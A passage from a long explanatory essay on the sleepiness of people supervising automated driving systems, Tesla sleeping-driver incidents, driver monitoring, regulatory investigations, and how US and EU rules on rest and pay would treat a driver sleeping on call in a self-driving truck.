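A Level 2 system that needs correcting every few minutes keeps its driver busy, but when it goes for weeks without a mistake, she has nothing to do but watch and less and less reason to watch. This is the position of Tesla owners, Chinese truckers with Level 2 systems, and safety observers in trucks that will one day run with no one on board. Google employees who tested the company's self-driving cars on their commutes stopped watching the road in 2012, when the technology was far cruder.

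### Watching is more tiring than driving

Many drivers are short of sleep without noticing it, because steering keeps them alert. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when people don't have to steer. Their 59 volunteers slept on their usual schedules, averaging about six hours a night. Each did two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, in random order. They drove one themselves, and in the other they kept their hands on the wheel and watched while the car drove itself.

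Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which are typical of someone falling asleep. After each drive, the volunteers rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 and took a five-minute reaction test, in which a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. The researchers ran the experiment three times, the last time with music the volunteers chose.

| Average per person | Supervising | Driving by hand |
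|---|---|---|
| **Rolling eye movements:** first group | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| Second group | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Group with music | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| **Sleepiness rating:** first group | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Second group | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Group with music | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| **Lapses:** first group | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Second group | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Group with music | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Music did not stop people from getting sleepier, but it seems to have protected their reactions, since the small difference in lapses in the last group could easily be due to chance.

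Just over a third of the volunteers reacted at least 15 milliseconds more slowly after supervising. Fifteen milliseconds is the average delay caused by a blood alcohol level of 0.5 g/L, the legal limit for drivers in much of Europe. At 105 km/h, a car travels less than half a metre in that time. The lapses matter more, because a driver who misses a signal may not brake at all. Nobody in the experiment had to take over from the car, so it does not show how many of the sleepy volunteers would have crashed.

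UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, tested takeovers in a simulator for its 2017 report *Tiredness and level 3*. Sixty people drove for up to an hour, half of them with a Level 3 system. Half of each group had slept for just under five hours and drove in the evening, while the rest had slept for nearly eight hours and drove during the day. Trained observers watched the drivers' faces and rated how tired they looked.

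Half of the short sleepers were moderately tired after about 20 minutes with the system on, compared with about 40 minutes when driving by hand. Signs of moderate tiredness included closing the eyes for up to a second and staring without blinking. Half of those who had slept normally reached this state after about 35 minutes with the system on, while those who drove by hand showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour. Some people fell asleep with the system on.

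When simulated rain forced the system to hand over, 90% of the tired drivers had their hands and feet on the controls within four seconds and had switched the system off within seven. They took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, so for several seconds they were driving without knowing what was behind them or how fast they were going. With enough warning, they still handled the traffic about as well as people who had been driving all along.

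UDV concluded that a Level 3 drive should last no more than 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do. A car at 130 km/h covers 32.5 km in that time, so the limit would remove much of the system's appeal. But the researchers had taken away the volunteers' phones, and a real Level 3 driver may watch a film or play a game. The report suggests that such a distraction, if the car controls it, could be safer than boredom.

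*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in a real car, which avoids the dullness particular to a simulator. On a test track in Stuttgart, 23 people spent 17 minutes in each of three roles: driving by hand, constantly supervising a Level 2 system, and riding with a Level 3 system that would warn them if they had to take over.

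After the Level 3 ride, people rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on the nine-point scale than after driving by hand, and their alpha brain waves, which strengthen with drowsiness, were stronger. The Level 2 ride did not differ significantly from manual driving. Having to watch the road may keep people alert for a quarter of an hour, though results from Flynn-Evans and colleagues suggest this effect wears off within 48 minutes. The car circled a two-kilometre loop at no more than 50 km/h, which is duller than most real trips.

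### Why people nap when they know it is forbidden

Some drivers plan to sleep rather than dozing off against their will. Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation*, came across this by accident while studying how people get used to automated driving. In their study, 30 of their volunteers used a simulated Level 3 system on six drives of 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers read them the wording of German law, which requires the driver to stay alert enough to take over.

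Two of the drives were deliberately monotonous. Before one of them, the volunteers slept at most four hours and started at six in the morning. The researchers had expected some sleep in a separate group with a Level 4 system, but they were surprised when EEG recordings showed that 14 of the 30 people with Level 3 also slept.

After the first drive, 17 of the 30 participants said they would sleep at least very occasionally if their own car had the system. Eleven of the 17 knew that sleeping was forbidden, three were unsure and three thought it was allowed. Twelve of the 17 slept during the study, compared with two of the 13 who had said they would never do it.

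The participants willing to sleep trusted the system more and watched the road less than those who rejected sleeping. On the first drive, they typically looked through the windscreen 19% of the time, compared with 34% for the others. By the sixth drive, the others still rejected sleeping, but their figure had fallen to 20%.

People were more cautious in face-to-face interviews, where only seven of 22 still said they would sleep. One saw time in the car as free time away from the children. Another said they would sleep after driving the same route many times without a handover request.

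That second reason is weak evidence of safety. Someone who has driven a 50 km commute 200 times has covered 10,000 km. If the system needs help once every 10,000 km on average, 37% of such drivers will have had no request (e^−1 ≈ 0.37), even though the system is still likely to need them within the next year.

Sleeping without consequences may also encourage people to do it again. In the drive after the short night, heavy rain triggered a handover request while 11 of the willing sleepers were asleep. Ten of them called the takeover harmless, but observers recorded driving errors in four of the 11 cases. The simulated system worked perfectly and nobody could get hurt, so fewer people would probably sleep in real traffic, at least at first.

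Some Level 2 drivers already misuse their systems on real roads. Wörle and Metz cite interviews with 103 of these drivers, in which 21 admitted tricking the car so they could take their hands off the wheel. Fifteen said they had driven with the system on while tired or not paying attention.

### Drivers found asleep in 2026

The evidence from the road is patchier, because it comes mainly from drivers whom someone happened to film or the police happened to stop. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers had been fined for using the system dangerously, according to Darth Sahara's *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026).

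In July someone filmed a driver apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car, according to Digital Trends. In November police in Ottawa stopped a Tesla driver whose eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports a penalty of 490 Canadian dollars.

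These cases cannot show how common the practice is. Some videos may be staged. Forty-three videos are also very few compared with Tesla's 1.7 million paying customers for Full Self-Driving (FSD), but most sleeping drivers go unnoticed, and nobody knows how many there are.

### The crash on Interstate 80

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla on Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, hit a parked police car with two officers inside. California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers had closed four lanes with flares and cones while they investigated an earlier crash that had killed a 19-year-old. The Tesla entered the closure at motorway speed, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

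Dashcam footage from two vehicles confirms the impact. Both officers were seriously injured and left hospital the next day. Two more officers standing behind the patrol car ran clear, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Investigators said the Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old man from Sacramento, was not drunk.

The claims that the driver was asleep and that FSD was driving both rest on what he told officers. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on at the moment of impact. The car's data logs could show whether it was, but the CHP had not released the car's model or software version.

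If his account is right, the system drove through flares, cones and flashing lights, and the driver monitoring neither kept him awake nor stopped the car in time. If the system was off, this was an ordinary drowsy-driving crash. A driver has a motive to blame the software, but he gains little by it here, because FSD is a Level 2 system and he was responsible either way. The CHP made the same point in a statement quoted in Police1's *Dashcam*.

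About a week after the crash, authorities had announced no charges, according to Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*. No later findings appear to have been published by early December.

Nine days later, another Tesla killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on the same motorway, in Vallejo, and the two crashes are easy to confuse. This driver also said FSD was on, but nothing in the police account suggests he was asleep. Dashcam video shows the pedestrian walking into the path of the car, which was doing about 70 mph, and the car braking and swerving before it hit him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). The crash raises the question of whether the car or an alert driver could have reacted sooner, but it adds no evidence about sleeping drivers.

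### How a car checks that its driver is awake

Most new driver-monitoring systems use a small camera that faces the driver. Software finds the face, estimates how far the eyelids are open and works out where the driver is looking. If the eyes stay closed or turned away for too long, the car warns the driver, gently at first and then more insistently. If she keeps ignoring the warnings, the car may slow down or block her from using the driving system for a while.

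Older systems check only whether someone is applying a little force to the steering wheel, and the weight of a sleeping person's hand can be enough to pass. Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera since 2024, but its cars still check for force on the wheel.

Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera that monitors the driver does not work in poor light, when something covers the lens, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The driver in British Columbia was wearing large sunglasses. Some owners also defeat the monitoring on purpose. Arguably, a car should not drive itself when it cannot monitor its driver.

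Even a camera with a clear view has to wait before it sounds an alarm, or it would react to every long blink. Suppose it waits for three seconds of closed eyes, then gives ten seconds of warnings before it starts to slow the car. At 105 km/h, the car would travel almost 380 metres in that time, far enough to pass from open road into a lane closure. A shorter wait would catch sleepers earlier but annoy drivers who are awake, giving them more reason to defeat the system. According to SlashGear, Elon Musk has promoted one recent version of FSD as nagging drivers less.

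A driver can also look at the road while thinking about something else, and the camera would not detect it. Manufacturers can undermine their own warnings too. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state. Yet Digital Trends reports that when someone asked Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

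Even if an alarm wakes a Level 2 driver, she is in charge while still groggy, because the car cannot be relied on to drive until she recovers.

### What the US regulator is investigating

The largest current federal investigation of FSD is mainly about whether the system detects when glare, dust or something else in the air reduces visibility, and whether it warns the driver properly. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends.

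A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million Teslas and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, such as running a red light. Neither investigation is mainly about sleeping drivers, but a car that fails to warn an attentive driver about fog will not help a sleeping one either.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, a simpler assistance system than its Full Self-Driving (FSD), did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that added clearer warnings and more checks on the driver. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that already had the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. Autopilot and FSD are different products, so a finding about one would not automatically apply to the other.

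In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the transport secretary whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with a blocked camera, or with drivers in hats and sunglasses. The answer would show whether NHTSA has examined the weakness that matters most when drivers sleep. Claims Journal reported no immediate reply from Tesla or the government.

### How practice fades as the system improves

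A driver who stays awake faces a problem that develops more slowly, because she gets fewer and fewer chances to practise. Suppose a truck driver covers 150,000 km a year with a system that sometimes needs her to take over.

| The system needs her once every | Times a year | Driving time between them, at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 15 | 125 hours |
| 100,000 km | 1.5 | 1,250 hours |
| 1,000,000 km | 0.15 | 12,500 hours |

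A driver who takes over 15 times a year does so every three or four weeks and remembers what it is like. At 1.5 times a year, about one driver in five would go a whole year without taking over (e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22). At the rate in the last row of the table, a driver would wait nearly seven years on average.

Fewer exceptions still make the truck safer, unless drivers get worse at handling them in the same proportion. Suppose an alert, practised driver mishandles one exception in 100. With 15 exceptions a year, she mishandles 0.15 a year. If the system becomes ten times better, leaving 1.5 exceptions a year, she would have to become ten times worse, mishandling one in ten, to cancel the improvement. Lack of practice alone would probably not make an experienced trucker that much worse.

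Sleep could easily cancel the tenfold improvement. If a sleeping driver mishandles every exception, being asleep for only about 9% of the distance is enough. These figures are invented, and some exceptions would end harmlessly even with nobody watching. But in Wörle and Metz's experiment, the typical participant who was willing to sleep did so for 20% of the time in the simulator drive after a short night.

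Bainbridge's warning that unused skills decay came from industrial plants, and researchers have since tested it in aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control had declined slightly but were mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as tracking their position or recognising an instrument failure. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse.

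If driving is similar to flying, a trucker who has supervised for years will still be able to steer and brake, but she may be slower to notice that the traffic ahead is behaving oddly or that the system has misread a lane closure. This is a cautious guess based on pilots, who, unlike most drivers, train regularly in simulators.

If the driver covered 2.29% of the distance by hand, as Shuangying Li did between Shanghai and Jinan, she would still drive more than 3,400 km a year. But this would be routine driving at both ends of the trip, and she would hardly ever practise for an emergency on a motorway. Hauliers could provide that practice in a simulator, or have drivers switch the system off for part of some trips.

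### Could assistance prevent drowsy-driving crashes?

The case for these systems starts with drivers who already fall asleep in ordinary cars. Drowsy driving plays a part in up to 20% of crashes, according to research cited by Flynn-Evans and colleagues. Someone who nods off without assistance may leave the lane within seconds. A Level 2 system would probably keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead until an alarm woke the driver. The assisted car is therefore very likely safer for someone who would have fallen asleep anyway.

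Independent crash data support simpler safety features. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite studies in which cars with collision warnings, automatic emergency braking or blind-spot monitoring were 27% to 56% less likely to crash than cars without them. But these features step in when a person makes a mistake while driving. They don't take over the steering for an hour, so they give the driver little reason to stop paying attention.

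In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found little evidence that Level 2 systems from BMW and Nissan prevented crashes. According to Claims Journal, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, said in April 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety. Neither finding rules out a benefit for drowsy drivers, because greater inattention among other drivers could hide it in the overall results.

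Driver assistance could prevent crashes caused by drowsiness without reducing the total number of crashes. As a rough example, suppose that drowsiness causes 20 of every 100 crashes and assistance prevents half of them, or 10. If drivers also pay less attention because the car seems to be driving well enough, a 12.5% rise in the other 80 crashes would add 10 and cancel the gain.

Assistance may also cause some of the drowsiness it protects against. In the three experiments by Flynn-Evans and colleagues, signs of drifting off were between three and eight times as common when people supervised as when they drove. If actual sleep increased as much, each episode would have to be only a third to an eighth as dangerous for the overall risk to stay the same. A system that holds its lane well might reduce the danger that much on a quiet motorway, but probably not at a lane closure like the one near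 Fairfield.

Manufacturers often answer such doubts by comparing crash rates with and without the system. The comparison is unreliable because people use assistance mostly where driving is already safest. In a hypothetical example, cars crash 0.4 times per million kilometres on motorways and 1.6 times in towns, with or without the system. If 90% of assisted driving and 30% of manual driving is on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.52 and the manual rate is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.24. The assisted rate is 58% lower even though the system prevents no crashes.

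Adjusting for the type of road removes only part of the problem. Assisted cars tend to be newer and have better brakes and headlights. Drivers may switch the system off in heavy snow, so the most dangerous kilometres count as manual driving. When an alert driver grabs the wheel in time to prevent a crash, the system's record looks better as a result. Mileage figures also don't show which drivers were sleepy, or which ones set out at midnight only because the car would do most of the driving.

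In a fair test, researchers would switch the system on for a randomly chosen half of a large group of similar drivers and count every crash in both halves, whether or not the system was on at the time. To detect a 10% difference reliably, they would need about 1,500 crashes in the half without it. If each driver covers 20,000 km a year and crashes once every 500,000 km, that means about 37,500 drivers in each half for a year. Tesla has more than enough customers for such a trial.

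## Does sleeping on call count as rest, and is it paid?

In the European Union, sleep in a moving truck never counts towards a driver's daily rest. In the United States it can count while a second person drives, but there is no rule on whether it still counts when an automated system is driving. Both places regulate pay separately from rest, so an hour in the bunk can count as rest and still be paid work under pay law.

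The rules contain little about how well the driver sleeps. Researchers have studied people who sleep in moving trucks and people who sleep while waiting for an alarm, but apparently not people who do both at once.

### Sleep in a moving truck

For the American study *Impact of Sleeper Berth Usage on Driver Fatigue*, Dingus, Neale and colleagues (2002) fitted two long-haul trucks with sensors and lent them to haulage companies for ordinary freight trips of up to ten days. They recruited 30 lone drivers and 13 teams of two. The lone drivers slept with the truck parked, while team drivers mostly slept as their partner drove.

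The drivers wore a headset to bed that detected eyelid and head movements. Sensors in the mattress measured vibration, and others measured noise, light and temperature. The drivers also wore a headset for two or three nights at home and filled in a survey each time they woke. Because of equipment failures and missing records, the comparison with sleep at home included only 21 drivers, and the analysis of what woke them included 16.

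| Average per driver | Lone drivers | Team drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep per 24 hours on the road, by their own account | 6 h | Just over 7 h |
| Awakenings per sleep period at home | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |
| Awakenings per sleep period on the road | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Awakenings per hour of sleep on the road | 1.16 | 3.68 |

By the last measure, team drivers woke once for every 16 minutes of sleep and lone drivers once for every 52. Team drivers were also asleep for only about half as much of their time in bed as they were at home.

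The researchers checked the minutes before each awakening for a change in bunk conditions. They named vibration as a possible cause of 117 of the team drivers' 181 awakenings, but only two of the lone drivers' 76. They relied on judgement to identify these causes, and a jolt shortly before someone wakes may be a coincidence.

The headset may also have exaggerated the difference, because a moving truck shakes the sensors. Dingus and colleagues had to score the recordings by hand and advised caution. In the surveys, team drivers did not report significantly more awakenings than lone drivers, although people often forget waking briefly. Drivers also varied widely. One team driver woke about once every two hours of sleep and another about seven times an hour.

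Team drivers nevertheless drove more safely. They averaged 40.3 critical events, such as leaving the lane, compared with 146 for lone drivers, according to Truck News' *FMCSA study examines driver sleep patterns*. Lone drivers also had 16 of the 20 episodes of severe drowsiness. Dingus and colleagues think lone drivers kept driving when exhausted, while team drivers could hand over to their partner.

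An on-call driver would have a partner of this kind only on the motorway, not for the last few kilometres through town.

Better bunks might help. Dingus and colleagues suggested more soundproofing between the cab and the bunk, which they expected to be easier than reducing vibration. Researchers at Oregon Health and Science University have since completed a trial of cab improvements and a sleep and health programme for team drivers, described in MedPath's *Tech4Rest Trial With Team Truck Drivers*.

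### Sleep while waiting for an alarm

A team driver can usually expect her partner to let her sleep, but an on-call driver knows the truck may wake her. Engineers on ships with unattended engine rooms sleep under the same conditions. Torsvall (1987), in *Sleep at sea*, asked 49 engineers on Swedish merchant ships to keep a sleep diary for one to three months.

Sleep diaries record only what the sleeper notices, so Lars Torsvall and Torbjörn Åkerstedt took EEG recordings of a small group of engineers for *Disturbed Sleep While Being On-Call* (1988). The engineers had less deep sleep when they were on call, even before any alarm had sounded. The researchers suspected that the engineers were uneasy because they expected to be woken.

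The truck study therefore suggests that motion affects sleep, and the ship study suggests that expecting an alarm does too. Neither shows how the two effects combine. A driver already sleeping lightly because she expects a call might wake more easily when the truck hits a bump, but she might also get used to both after a few weeks.

An alarm that the driver expects may not have this effect. If she knows that the truck will wake her at half past three for her exit, the alarm is much like an ordinary alarm clock. The engineers, by contrast, did not know whether or when they would be called. A system that handled nearly all night-time problems by itself might therefore let its driver sleep better, even if it woke her at the same time every morning.

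Researchers could test whether being on call affects sleep by using existing two-driver teams. On randomly chosen nights, they could tell the resting driver that she might have to get up, and on the other nights promise not to wake her. The truck would be moving on both kinds of night, so any difference in her sleep would come from being on call.

### What an American driver can log as rest

American hours-of-service rules let truck drivers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, after which they must take 10 hours off. Time in the sleeper berth can count towards those 10 hours even if the truck is moving.

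Under the rules, a driver is on duty from the time she starts work or must be "in readiness to work" until she is free of all responsibility for that work, except while she is resting in a sleeper berth. An on-call driver is in readiness to work and in the berth at the same time. A haulier could argue that she is off duty, because the exception does not require another person to be driving. The regulator could reply that she still has some responsibility for the truck.

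Existing guidance from the regulator, the FMCSA, partly supports the haulier. A driver who has to carry a pager in case of a new assignment logs that time as off duty, and a brief phone call from the haulier does not end her rest. But a driver with a pager can be at home, while a driver sleeping on call has to stay in the truck and may have to drive it soon after waking.

In 2019 the FMCSA asked the public which of its rules should change for automated trucks. It treated time at the controls of a Level 4 truck, in the cab or remotely, as driving time, according to FreightWaves' *Driverless trucks debated ahead of proposed regulations*. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety* reports that the agency also wants hours-of-service rules to cover remote drivers who can take control. These positions leave open how to log the hours of someone asleep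 in the bunk.

But Jeff Loftus, who heads the agency's technology division, said the hours rules might have to change when half of a driving team is not human, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations*.

In 2023 FMCSA proposed a simulator study with about 80 professional drivers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Proposes Study of Autonomous Trucks and Team Drivers* lists four arrangements, including a driver who shares a Level 4 truck with its automated system and one who leads an automated truck from another vehicle. According to a later FMCSA notice, *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving System (ADS) Team Driving Applications*, the results would help the agency judge requests for relief from the hours-of-service rules.

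FMCSA was still working on the project in November 2025, when it issued a privacy assessment, *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving Systems Team Driving Applications (ADS-Teams)* (2025). Researchers can use a simulator to study how tired or distracted drivers become during a shift, but they would need trucks on real roads to find out whether drivers recover over a week of nights in a moving bunk.

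New legislation may not settle the question either. A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would make clear that the hours rules do not apply to an automated truck without a human driver aboard, but this would not cover a truck with a driver in its bunk. The FMCSA planned to propose a rule on automated trucks in August 2026 but missed that date, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

A separate proposal could matter more to a driver whose sleep is interrupted. Drivers can already split their ten hours of rest into two periods, but one must include at least seven consecutive hours in the berth. FMCSA's *Pilot Program to Allow Commercial Drivers to Split Sleeper Berth Time* would relax this rule for about 256 drivers. They could take two five-hour periods, according to CCJ's *FMCSA offers details on proposed HOS-flexibility pilot programs* (2025).

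### Why a moving bunk gives no daily rest in Europe

The main European rules are in Regulation (EC) No 561/2006. A driver needs 11 hours of rest in each 24-hour period but can shorten this rest to nine hours up to three times between weekly rests. She may rest in the truck only if it has suitable sleeping facilities and is stationary.

A two-driver team can go longer than a lone driver before it must stop. Each driver in the team must take nine hours of rest within 30 hours of the end of their last rest period, so the truck can run for up to 21 hours before it parks for both to rest. A lone driver must take nine hours of rest within 24 hours, which leaves at most 15 hours before stopping.

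A team could therefore complete the 18.75-hour, 1,500 km trip without a long stop, but an on-call driver could not. The regulation defines a team as at least two drivers in the vehicle, and software does not count as a driver. Unless the law changes, the on-call driver would have to park for nine hours even if she had just slept for eight.

Since 2020, the EU regulation has explicitly allowed a driver to take a 45-minute break in the moving truck while her partner drives, provided she is not helping. After 4.5 hours at the wheel, this break allows her to drive again, but it does not count toward her daily rest.

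Her other time in the moving truck is usually a "period of availability", which is neither working time nor rest. Directive 2002/15/EC, on the working time of transport workers, uses this term for time when someone may leave their workstation but must be ready to answer a call, such as when a driver is waiting at a border. For people who drive in a team, it includes time spent beside the driver or in the bunk while the truck is moving.

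The idea suits an on-call driver well, but the wording may not cover her, because the directive counts the truck as a workstation and she cannot leave it on the motorway. The provision for time in the bunk could cover her only if she and the automated system counted as a team.

The tachograph, which records drivers' hours, logs driving whenever the truck moves and assigns it to the driver whose card is in the first slot. If the sleeping driver left her card there for eight hours while the truck drove itself, the record would show eight hours of illegal driving without a break.

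European law already lets a driver on a ferry or train interrupt her daily rest twice, for up to an hour in total, if she has access to a bunk. She can use this time to drive on and off the ferry, for example. Lawmakers could adapt this rule for on-call drivers, but unlike truck drivers on a ferry, they would be expected to help if something went wrong during the trip.

### When American law treats time in the bunk as work

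The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay at least $7.25 for each hour of work, but it does not define work. Under the Labor Department's older guidance, employers could leave out up to eight hours of sleep on a trip of at least 24 hours. They had to pay for sleep on shorter trips, according to SHRM's *Do Truck Drivers Need to Be Paid While Sleeping?*

The U.S. Department of Labor (2019) replaced this in an opinion letter with a simpler interpretation, under which employers could presume they did not have to pay for any time in the berth if the driver was free of all duties. Even this letter may not have covered an on-call driver. A passage in Land Line's *Department of Labor withdraws opinion on sleeper berth pay* relies on an assurance that the driver was "not on call to perform work".

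The U.S. Department of Labor (2021) withdrew the letter because it conflicted with the department's long-standing interpretation. The department relaunched its opinion letter programme in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Labor Issues Six Opinion Letters Addressing FLSA and FMLA*, so its position could change again.

In December 2023 a federal appeals court decided *Montoya v. CRST Expedited, Inc*, a case about trainees at the trucking company CRST, which paired them in teams and paid each driver for half the team's miles. Judge Lipez (2023) gives the example of Juan Carlos Montoya, who drove with a partner from Iowa to Oregon and earned $333.88 in that pay period, including a signing bonus.

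CRST counted 33 hours of work, which made the driver's pay $10.12 an hour. He had also spent 15.61 hours in the berth beyond the first eight hours each day. If those hours also counted as work, he had earned $333.88 for 48.61 hours, or $6.87 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage.

The court ruled that these hours were work because they mainly benefited CRST. Montoya could watch films or go online, but he was confined to a small, noisy space until the truck stopped. His presence also let CRST keep the truck moving for 20 or more hours a day. The court compared him with firefighters in a 1944 case, whose time counted as work even while they played cards and waited for an alarm.

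CRST argued that the road safety rules counted this time as off duty. The court replied that those rules exist to prevent tired driving and do not determine whether time is paid. One US agency can therefore count a driver's time as rest while another counts the same time as work.

An on-call driver would have a stronger claim than Montoya in one respect, because her employer has her aboard partly so that the truck can wake her. In Montoya's case, the court had no example of anyone at CRST interrupting a driver's time in the berth for work, although it noted that a partner could ask for help in an emergency. But the on-call driver's employer could argue that a Level 4 truck keeps moving whether or not she is in the bunk, so her confinement benefits the business less than Montoya's did.

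The ruling binds federal courts only in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico. The appeals court for the western states took the opposite view in a brief unpublished opinion in 2017, and lower courts elsewhere have disagreed with one another.

It is also unclear whether sleep counts as work on trips of less than 24 hours. One federal regulation treats employees on duty for less than 24 hours as working even while asleep. Another makes an exception for truck drivers who are allowed to sleep in adequate facilities. The on-call driver's overnight run seems to fall under both.

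Even if the law counts a driver's sleep as work, her pay may not rise. Courts generally divide the week's earnings by the week's hours and check whether the result meets the minimum wage. A driver who earns $1,500 a week would still get $8.93 an hour if all 168 hours counted, which is above the federal minimum. The Montoya ruling therefore mainly protects low-paid drivers such as trainees.

### European rulings on standby

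European courts have mostly dealt with people on call in other jobs. In *Jaeger* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a doctor on call in a hospital was working even while he slept in a room there. In *Matzak* (2018), it reached the same conclusion about a firefighter who waited at home but had to get to the station within eight minutes.

The court set out a more general test in *Radiotelevizija Slovenija* (2021), a case about a technician at a remote transmitter who had an hour to respond. Standby away from the workplace counts entirely as working time only if its conditions very significantly limit what the worker can do with the time. If the employer requires the worker to stay at a workplace that is not also their home, the whole standby period normally counts as working time.

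By that reasoning, an on-call driver resembles the doctor, since she has to stay in the truck. But these cases concern the general Working Time Directive, and road transport has its own directive, which treats a team's time in the bunk as availability. The court does not appear to have decided which approach applies to someone asleep in a truck that drives itself.

Whether sleeping on call counts as rest would affect how much the driver could work before and after it. Drivers who work at night may normally work no more than ten hours in 24, so if eight hours of standby counted as work, she could work only two more.

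EU law leaves pay for standby time to member countries. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2011 that a haulier had to pay a co-driver for time he spent riding along, even though that time did not count towards his working-hours limit. A contract can set a lower rate for such time, but not one below the German minimum wage.

### One night under both systems

Suppose a driver starts at 21:00 after a full rest, drives to the motorway and is in her bunk by 22:00. At 00:30 the truck stops safely at a lane closure that is not on its map. She gets up, drives past it and is back in the bunk at 01:00.

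At 04:00 the truck wakes her again because of fog ahead. The fog lifts, and she goes back to bed after 15 minutes without having driven. She gets up at 06:00 and reaches the warehouse at 07:00.

She was in the bunk for 7.25 of the eight hours, in stretches of 2.5, 3 and 1.75 hours.

| 22:00 to 06:00 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Up to 7.5 h if she is off duty in the bunk, none if being on call is duty (**unsettled**) | None |
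| Work | 0.5–0.75 h if her sleep is excluded, 8 h if it counts (**unsettled**) | 0.5–0.75 h if the rest is availability, 8 h if it is standby at the workplace (**unsettled**) |
| Hours that require pay | The same as her hours of work, for the minimum wage (**unsettled**) | Depends on the country; in Germany probably 8 h, some perhaps at a lower rate (**unsettled** for automated trucks) |

Work time is given as ranges because it depends on how the 04:00 alarm is counted. The fifteen minutes spent waiting for the fog to clear could count as work, or the American regulator could treat them like a brief phone call. The half-hour at the lane closure is work under either system.

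In the United States, the way the rules treat the night also determines when the driver can start another long shift.

| How the rules treat the night | Further rest needed from 07:00 | Ready to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the bunk is off duty, and nothing had woken her | 2 h | 09:00 |
| Time in the bunk is off duty, but the lane closure interrupts it | 7 h in the bunk | 14:00 |
| All eight hours are on duty | 10 h | 17:00 |

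Half an hour of work at the lane closure would therefore delay her next shift by five hours, because it leaves her without seven consecutive hours in the bunk. She could be ready at 12:00 if the pilot programme's split applied to her and the alarm at 04:00 did not count as an interruption. In the EU, the interruptions do not affect her rest. She needs 11 hours of rest, in a stationary truck or elsewhere, which would last until 18:00. If she can use a shortened rest, she needs nine hours, until 16:00.

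If the same night were part of a trip of 24 hours or more in the United States, she and her employer could agree to exclude up to eight hours of sleep from her working time. Interruptions would still count as work. If she could not get at least five hours of sleep, federal rules would count the whole period as work.

She would have to sleep for 69% of her 7.25 hours in the bunk to reach five hours. She might well think she had, since team drivers in the study by Dingus and colleagues believed they slept for more than seven hours a day. But if the share of their time in bed that they spent asleep was really only half what it was at home, the average driver slept for at most 50% of that time. If she had to prove how little she had slept, she could ask for the truck's records of her sleep.

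## What happens to drivers' jobs, hours and pay?

Hauliers would need fewer drivers long before they could operate without any. Suppose 300 lone drivers now carry all the freight on the 1,500 km route. The other arrangements would need different numbers of drivers to carry the same freight.

| Who is aboard | Drivers needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A team | 400 | 200 trucks, each making 50% more trips with two drivers |
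| A lone driver, with or without Level 2 | 300 | The truck parks while she rests |
| An on-call driver | 200 | 200 trucks with one driver each, if her time in the bunk counts as rest |
| Nobody | 64, all local | Four hours of local work per trip replace 18.75 hours at the wheel |

These figures leave out loading, control-room staff and any growth in freight, but they suggest that letting drivers sleep on call could eliminate a third of lone drivers' jobs, or half of team drivers' jobs, even with a driver still in every truck.

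### Two drivers become one in China

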